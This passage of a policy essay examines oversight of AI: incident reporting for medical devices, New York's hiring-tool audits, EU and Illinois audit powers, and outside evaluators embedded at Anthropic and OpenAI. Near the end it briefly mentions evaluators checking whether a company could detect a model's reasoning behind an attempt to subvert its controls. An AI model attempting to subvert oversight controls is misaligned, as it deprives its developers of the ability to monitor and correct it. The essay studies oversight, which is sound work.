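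The reports can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many uses went unreported. They also favour visible faults. A radiologist notices a blurred image but has no reason to report that a model now misses 12% of collapsed lungs instead of 8%, since each miss looks like an ordinary difficult case. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports for about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging their safety and effectiveness.

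That conclusion seems right for gradual decline in performance, which hospitals would need to detect by comparing the model's outputs with later diagnoses. Incident reports are still useful for finding broken inputs, even without an explanation of the model. FDA inspectors can examine a manufacturer's complaint files and test records.

### One violation found, or seventeen

New York City has tried a lighter form of supervision that relies on published audits. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

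The employer pays the auditor to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The auditor needs outcomes by sex and ethnicity but no explanation of how the tool ranks people.

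The weak point was determining which employers had to comply. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't fall under the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't calculate the compliance rate from these figures.

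The city's own enforcers had the same trouble. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible department. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were unproven, but the gap is too large to be explained by borderline cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

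The department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, and candidates often didn't know that a tool had screened them, according to a summary of the Comptroller's audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). People who don't know about the tool can't complain about it, so a department that waits for complaints will receive few. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

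Publication alone seems a poor basis for enforcement. Officials could work from a register of covered tools, and a power to inspect hiring records would let them check employers that published nothing.

### The Commission and general-purpose models

A fault in a language model can affect far more organisations than form 7 did. If the lender's agent runs on a general-purpose model, which developers can adapt to many tasks, the agent's provider may be unable to repair the underlying behaviour. The European Commission supervises such models under the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules with fines. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider.

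The Commission can first request documents. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

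On paper, this is much more than the test access outside researchers usually get. The Act doesn't require anyone to explain the model's outputs, but the phrase about technical means could plausibly let the Commission's experts study the model's activations as well as its answers. Providers bear the cost of complying with requests. The Act sets no fee for an evaluation, so the EU presumably pays for its own staff and experts.

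The Commission also receives incident reports on the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines similar to those for high-risk systems, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

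### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require outside audits, whereas the EU AI Act leaves evaluation to the Commission's discretion. The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies.

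The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit mainly compares the company's records with its promises, so the auditor doesn't need an explanation of how the model works. The auditor also has to assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. OpenAI's handling of its early warnings suggests that this assessment could be the most useful part of the audit.

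The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These protections are sensible, but a developer that picks its auditor each year can still avoid a strict one.

A subtler weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves. The law prescribes the subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but leaves most of the content to the company. A developer that promises little could therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that misreads payslips at 25 lenders falls far below that level of harm.

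Companies must publish the report within 30 days, but they may first remove trade secrets and other sensitive material, so the state may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted version. The law does exempt unredacted reports "in the possession of" the authorities from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them.

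### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Later that month, both firms and other large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

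The argument for deeper access is that external testing has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results beyond the settings tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that without deeper access it may soon become hard to verify companies' claims that they can keep control of their models.

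Anthropic moved first. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The company is developing three levels of access:

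| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge it | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as at the second level | METR |

METR can do most of its work with transcripts, monitoring records and interviews. Excluding the architecture probably matters more for methods that examine a model's internals.

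OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gives them some of the resources that its own researchers use, such as saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their work includes explaining the model. Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor training, while Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls.

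The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that selected access for a pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The terms he quotes support that argument. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

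That restriction could matter a lot. In the Hugging Face incident, a log could show that a tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but only the staff could explain why they let the test continue. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes their account.

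Funding the evaluators is also difficult. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, while nonprofits in the pilots under discussion would use their own funds. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has asked companies to avoid ties of this kind. A self-funded nonprofit is more independent but may be unable to keep six people in an office for years. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that assigns the evaluators, would address both problems, but it would require a law, and the accord is voluntary.
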